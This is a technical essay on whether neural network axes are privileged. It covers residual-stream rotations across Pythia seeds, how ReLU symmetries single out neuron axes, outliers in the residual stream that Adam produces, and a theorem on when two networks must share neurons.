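A random rotation has a diagonal sum near zero, so its distance from the identity is about √1024 = 32.0. The fitted rotations averaged 31.99. But a random reordering leaves only about one of the 512 units in place, so its distance is about √1022 = 31.97, and the measurement cannot separate the two hypotheses. McCann also compared the angles by which R turns its planes with those of random rotations and found no difference. A random reordering of many units would probably pass this test too, because it also turns planes by angles spread almost evenly around the circle.

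The distance from R to the nearest reordering is more informative, because it would be zero if the seeds had the same units in a different order. McCann measured 29.6, which rules out anything close to a one-to-one correspondence between the coordinates. He attributes the small reduction from 32.0 to the search itself, which finds a slightly better reordering for any random matrix. A rough calculation for a random rotation gives nearly the same figure. The largest of the 512 entries in a row averages about 0.134, and if every row could be matched to its largest entry, the distance would be √(1024 − 2 × 512 × 0.134), or 29.8. The measured value is slightly lower, which might reflect a weak preference for the original axes like the one de Varda and colleagues found. The difference is too small to rely on, since a search that also allows sign flips would find closer matches in a random matrix.

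Other results suggest that a rotation is only part of the explanation. After rotation, an autoencoder latent's activations on two seeds had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. The rotation probably aligns the directions of largest variance, which matter most for reconstruction, and leaves many weaker features unmatched.

McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared the directions their latents write in. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a latent and its closest match in another seed averaged 0.91 to 0.93. Such high similarity is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, which would turn the same feature to an unrelated direction. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the closest match by chance would have a similarity of only about 0.18. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random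 weights and changed little during training.

Both studies of Pythia seeds suggest that residual-stream coordinates are mostly arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues provide better evidence of how much agreement remains, because they compared the original and rotated axes directly.

### Why MLP neurons can still match

Even if the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, the MLP neurons need not be. As mentioned for merging transformers, two MLP neurons can activate on the same words although their weights look unrelated. If a second network differs from the first only by a rotation R of its residual stream, its MLP input weights are W_in Rᵀ, and its neurons receive

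W_in Rᵀ R x = W_in x

because Rᵀ undoes R. Every MLP neuron therefore keeps its activation. The universal neurons in GPT-2 are therefore compatible even with McCann's claim.

The small gap measured by de Varda and colleagues could also come from a few strongly matched units. An average gap of 0.021 could mean that every unit has a tiny advantage, or that 3.5% of units have an advantage of 0.6 and the rest have none. Similarly, the 4.16% of MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that count as universal each have an excess correlation above 0.5, but together they add only a little over 0.021 to the average over all neurons. This figure is close to the residual stream gap by coincidence, since the two come from different parts of the network and different measures.

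Averaging activations over a sentence also makes specialized units harder to detect. A unit that responds only to the word "river" would be active in few of the sentences, if any, and the other tokens in those sentences would dilute its activation. Gurnee and colleagues recorded every token separately, which made matches on rare words much more likely.

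## Why the nonlinearity could make individual neurons special

The nonlinearity is the main theoretical reason to expect individual neurons to matter in MLP layers. The residual stream has no nonlinearity, so we would expect its individual coordinates to be arbitrary.

### Which changes of axes a nonlinearity allows

In a layer without a nonlinearity, the next layer can undo any rotation of the axes. This no longer works with a ReLU, because rotating before the ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose inputs for some example are (1, −1). Rotating these inputs by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives (0.71, 0.71).

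The next layer can't compensate with a matrix other than the rotation either. Consider the inputs (0, −1), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0). If we rotate first, the inputs become (0.71, −0.71) and the ReLU gives (0.71, 0). No matrix can turn (0, 0) into (0.71, 0), because every matrix maps (0, 0) to itself.

In contrast, swapping the two neurons' values and doubling them gives the same result before or after the ReLU. Swapping and doubling first turns the inputs (1, −1) into (−2, 2), and the ReLU then gives (0, 2). Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), and swapping and doubling that also gives (0, 2).

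*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies the changes of axes before a nonlinearity that have an equivalent change after it.

| Nonlinearity | Changes that a later matrix can undo |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| Sigmoid | Reordering |
| ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Bell-shaped curve | Reordering and sign flips |
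| Power function xᵈ | Reordering and rescaling by any number except zero |

Every nonlinearity in the table allows reordering, the permutation symmetry that makes neuron matching necessary, but none allows a general rotation. For the ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues proved that if a finite set of directions stays the same under all the allowed changes, every direction in it lies along a neuron axis, so these axes are the only ones that the layer's symmetries single out.

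They tested the argument on a small image classifier by changing the axes of one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Randomly reordering and rescaling the axes lowered the accuracy much less than randomly rotating them did.

They then joined parts of networks trained from different seeds, as Csiszárik and colleagues had done, using 32 pairs of networks with about 91% accuracy. When the parts were connected by an arbitrary linear map, the combined networks were again nearly as accurate as the originals. When the connection could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points in all but one layer. Much of the difference between two seeds is therefore reordering and rescaling, which the ReLU permits, but the remaining gap shows that their neurons are not simply reordered and rescaled copies.

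### Whether training puts features on the axes

The symmetry argument is only about the architecture, so the claim that training places features on the neuron axes needs its own evidence. Untrained networks contain the same nonlinearities, but Dravid and colleagues found very few matching neurons between them.

Godfrey and colleagues looked for such evidence with network dissection, a method that checks whether a unit's activation coincides with a predefined visual concept, such as a type of object or texture. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number of units that passed this check fell as the researchers rotated the axes. Rotation made no difference in a version they trained without the ReLU that normally acts on the outputs they examined. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this ReLU, the number rose. This is what we would expect if the nonlinearity makes concepts align with the neuron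 axes. However, the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer concept units on any axes, so their counts had less room to fall.

A nonlinearity is not enough to make each neuron represent a single feature. In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five ReLU neurons to store ten features of decreasing importance. When the features were often active, neurons tended to represent one feature each. As the researchers made the features rarer, the neurons became polysemantic.

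In a second experiment, the network had to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs with 40 neurons. One way to do this is

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

which takes two neurons per input, so 40 neurons can handle 20 inputs. With inputs that were often active, each neuron did represent a single input. With sparse inputs, the network computed more than 20 absolute values, less precisely, by sharing neurons among them. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important inputs were usually monosemantic, while others represented mixtures. The capacity model of Dravid and colleagues assumes a similar division of neurons in large networks.

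All these runs used the same architecture and differed only in the sparsity of the data. A ReLU layer can therefore align features with individual neurons or spread them across several, depending on what it has to store.

The storage experiment also showed that a nonlinearity singles out a neuron's axis only if the data reach the point where the function bends. When the researchers gave the five neurons biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons' inputs above zero. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so these neurons behaved linearly, and one could have rotated them freely.

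*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) proposes directly measuring whether a trained layer's activations cluster around the directions that the activation function singles out. The method can also detect activations that avoid those directions.

### Outliers in the residual stream

The symmetry argument implies that the coordinates of the residual stream should be arbitrary. If they were, a feature would normally spread over all of them. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, each would carry only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of the feature's size.

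Tim Dettmers had reported the opposite in large language models, where a few coordinates had values up to 20 times larger than any other. Researchers at Anthropic reproduced this in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had values beyond ±6 at some point in the test text.

To avoid depending on a threshold, they used kurtosis. Here it describes how the 1,280 values of the stream vary for a single token, rather than how one neuron's activation varies over many tokens, as it did for the universal neurons. If features lie along random directions, these values follow a bell-shaped curve and have a kurtosis of 3. If 1,279 values follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the last value is 20, that one outlier raises the kurtosis to about 74.

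The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3. A value above 3 implies that the axes are privileged, but a value of 3 doesn't prove that they are arbitrary, because features with bell-shaped activations would give 3 on any axes.

To find the cause of the outliers, the researchers tested layer normalization, which depends slightly on the axes because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each its own scale. The outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that does neither.

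Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a very large number to a very small one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. When the researchers rotated the trained model's stream and adjusted the matrices to match, the loss barely changed from about 3.02. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these performed as well as the original.

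In one of these last models, every layer used the same rotation, so all layers computed in one set of axes while the stream stored information in another. The outliers appeared in the axes of computation, while the stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the other model, each layer had its own rotation, and the outliers nearly vanished. The effect therefore seems to need many layers that work in the same axes. Since the model could perform well without the outliers, the researchers saw them as a side effect of training and tentatively attributed them to the optimizer.

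### The Adam optimizer

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Most language models are trained with some version of Adam, which also divides each weight's change by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. This makes the update depend on the choice of axes.

For example, take two weights with a gradient of (3, 4). Gradient descent moves them along this direction. Adam's first step divides each number by its own size, so it moves them along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is the gradient's direction. Adam's step therefore depends on which axes we use to describe the problem.

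*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that a change of coordinates leaves Adam's training unaffected only if it reorders the coordinates, with or without sign flips. Gradient descent and several newer optimizers, such as Muon, are also unaffected by rotations. Singh tested this in attention heads, where query and key weights affect the attention scores only through their product. He trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function, with one's query and key weights a rotated version of the other's. Under gradient descent, the two stayed equivalent apart from rounding errors. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%.

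Singh's experiment shows that Adam responds to the axes, but not whether it causes the outliers. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not depend on the axes. With Adam, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent, it stayed near 0, although the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

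This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in a small transformer. Caples and Neuhaus call it conclusive for transformer language models in general, but one experimental setup this small can't establish that. They also don't explain how Adam draws features towards particular coordinates.

Outliers within one network also don't show that different networks agree. Adam would treat the coordinates as special in every seed, but its formula doesn't determine which feature belongs on which coordinate. De Varda and colleagues found a small preference for the original axes across language models and suggest how Adam might contribute to it. Adam scales each MLP output weight separately, which might leave some stream coordinates with input from only a few MLP neurons. Such a coordinate would respond much like those neurons, so if the neurons recur in other models, the coordinate would too.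 No one has tested this explanation yet. It would fit their finding that the preference is almost absent before training and grows during it, but so would any other cause that acts through training.

### A theorem about shared neurons

The symmetry argument explains why a layer's neuron axes are special within one network. In *Contravariance Theory*, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi give conditions under which two networks must share them.

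Their theorem concerns the numbers that enter the ReLU. Two networks A and B agree linearly at a layer if one fixed linear map (plus a constant) turns A's numbers into B's for every input without losing information. Networks can agree in this way even if their individual neurons don't match. The theorem states that if A and B agree linearly at two adjacent layers, every neuron that the task uses in the earlier layer of A must have its own counterpart in B, up to a rescaling.

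For the ReLU, the proof rests on where each network bends:

1. The inputs to A's second layer are a linear function of the inputs to its first layer, except where some neuron's input crosses zero. There the slope changes, provided the neuron's output weights are not all zero.
2. The same holds for B, which bends where the inputs of its own neurons cross zero.
3. The two networks agree linearly at the second layer, and a linear map that loses no information can neither add a bend nor remove one. A and B must therefore bend on the same inputs.
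4. They also agree linearly at the first layer, so the input to each of B's neurons is a linear function of the inputs to A's neurons. If two such functions are zero in the same places, one is a multiple of the other. Each neuron in A therefore has a neuron in B whose input is a multiple of its own.

Suppose the axes differ, so that A has a neuron with input z₁ while B has only one with input z₁ + z₂. As (z₁, z₂) moves from (−0.1, 1) to (0.1, 1), z₁ crosses zero and the output of A's neuron bends. Over the same stretch, z₁ + z₂ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so the output of B's neuron does not bend, and no linear map between the two networks' second layers can remove this difference.

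A neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero on the data, its output weights are not all zero, and no other used neuron bends in the same place. This excludes neurons like those in the toy model, whose positive biases kept their inputs from crossing zero.

Let m be the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of the same general design can reach a given loss. If A reaches that loss and its layer has d neurons, then

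matched share ≥ m / d

If a task requires 40 neurons and the layer has 4,000, the theorem guarantees matches for only 1% of the layer. The actual share could be much higher, since every neuron the network uses must have a match. If the network uses 3,000 neurons, 75% of the layer would have matches, even though 40 neurons could solve the task.

The correlation studies would not count every match of this kind. The multiple in step 4 can be negative, in which case B's neuron is active exactly when A's is not. If the inputs follow a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, the two neurons' activations have a correlation of −0.47, but Gurnee and colleagues looked only for positive correlations.

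The theorem also applies to polysemantic neurons. A neuron that mixes ten features must still match one in the other network, provided the networks agree linearly at both layers. Two networks that mix the same features differently in superposition generally don't meet this condition, because their neurons span different subspaces.

### When the agreement is only approximate

Two trained networks never agree exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that tolerates errors:

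matched share ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω + ω′)² / (κ²d)

Here ω and ω′ are the typical errors of the linear maps at the two layers, ‖W‖ is the size of B's weights between those layers, and κ is a positive constant that depends on how close a match has to be and on the family of networks.

The guarantee depends heavily on κ. In an invented example, m is 3,000, d is 4,000 and the expression in brackets is 10. If κ is 0.5, at least 65% of neurons match. If κ is 0.2, the guarantee falls to 12.5%, and if κ is 0.1, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The proof shows that κ exists without giving its value, and the researchers haven't estimated it for any real architecture. Matches must therefore appear once the errors are small enough, but we can't yet calculate how small the errors need to be.

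A second pair of theorems explains why networks might agree linearly. If two networks agree at their last layer and neither has redundant neurons, the agreement spreads backwards through the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. It can fail only for exceptional sets of weights, which have zero probability of being drawn at random. They acknowledge that training doesn't draw weights at random, but see no reason for it to favour the exceptions.

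The approximate version of zippering multiplies the squared error at the last layer by the square of a constant for each layer it passes through. If every constant were 2, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million. Yamins and Nayebi credit ChatGPT-5.5 Pro with key ideas for the zippering proofs and say they verified all the proofs themselves.

### Whether trained language models meet the conditions

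The main theorems cover the ReLU and its smooth version, the softplus. An appendix extends the discussion to other functions, including the GELU, which GPT-2 and Pythia use. The OPT models use the ReLU, but the public collections of repeated training runs contain no OPT models, so there is no direct comparison between seeds for them.

For transformers, the theorem applies to MLP neurons and, in a different form, to attention heads. In the residual stream, it predicts linear agreement but no preference for particular coordinates. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues, who tested the residual stream, found no privileged axes in vision transformers. De Varda and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore doesn't predict the small preference for particular coordinates they measured in the residual stream.

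The condition of linear agreement is harder to meet. The residual streams of different Pythia-70m seeds agree well but not perfectly after a rotation, and different seeds can make substantially different predictions on rare words. A smooth function like the GELU bends everywhere, so nearly every neuron in GPT-2 probably counts as used. If two seeds agreed exactly, nearly every neuron would then have an exact counterpart, but only 1 to 4% are universal. The theorem is compatible with these counts only because the agreement is inexact, and it does not give an expected share without a value for κ.

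Yamins and Nayebi reproduce a result by Thobani and colleagues (2025), who compared AlexNet-like image classifiers trained from different seeds. Before each nonlinearity, one network's activations were nearly a linear function of another's, but this was much less true after it. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the drop as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities. But if every neuron had an exact counterpart up to a positive rescaling, the linear relationship would also hold after the nonlinearity. The drop therefore also suggests that many neurons do not match.

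The number of neurons a task requires is also unknown. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is often moderate or high, because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra neurons. They propose estimating m/d by removing neurons or retraining narrower networks. Zippering also requires layers without redundancy, but GPT-2 medium contains many near-duplicate neurons.

### What matching neurons can test

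A neuron that recurs across seeds far above its rotated baseline is good evidence that the axes are privileged. The match also shows that training used an individual axis in each network to represent similar content.

A missing match is much less informative, because two networks could use their neurons for different features. Suppose there are 100,000 useful features and each network has 1,000 neurons, each representing a single feature. If each network learns a random subset of the features, the two share about 1,000 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 10 of them. Only 1% of neurons would then have a match, even though every neuron is monosemantic. The share would be similar if most features were spread over many neurons and only a few had neurons of their own.

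The same caution applies to Khosla and Williams's rotation test. A score that stays the same under rotation would show that the two networks' axes are unrelated to each other, but each network's axes could still be special within that network. Adam, for example, seems to make the residual-stream coordinates special in this way.

Tests on a single network can separate these cases because they don't require a second network to have learned the same features. Two such tests are the kurtosis of the residual stream and network dissection under rotation. In a third, De Varda and colleagues trained linear classifiers and regressions to read linguistic properties from the residual streams of 12 language models. In all 12, the classifiers and regressions relied on fewer coordinates along the original axes than along randomly rotated ones.
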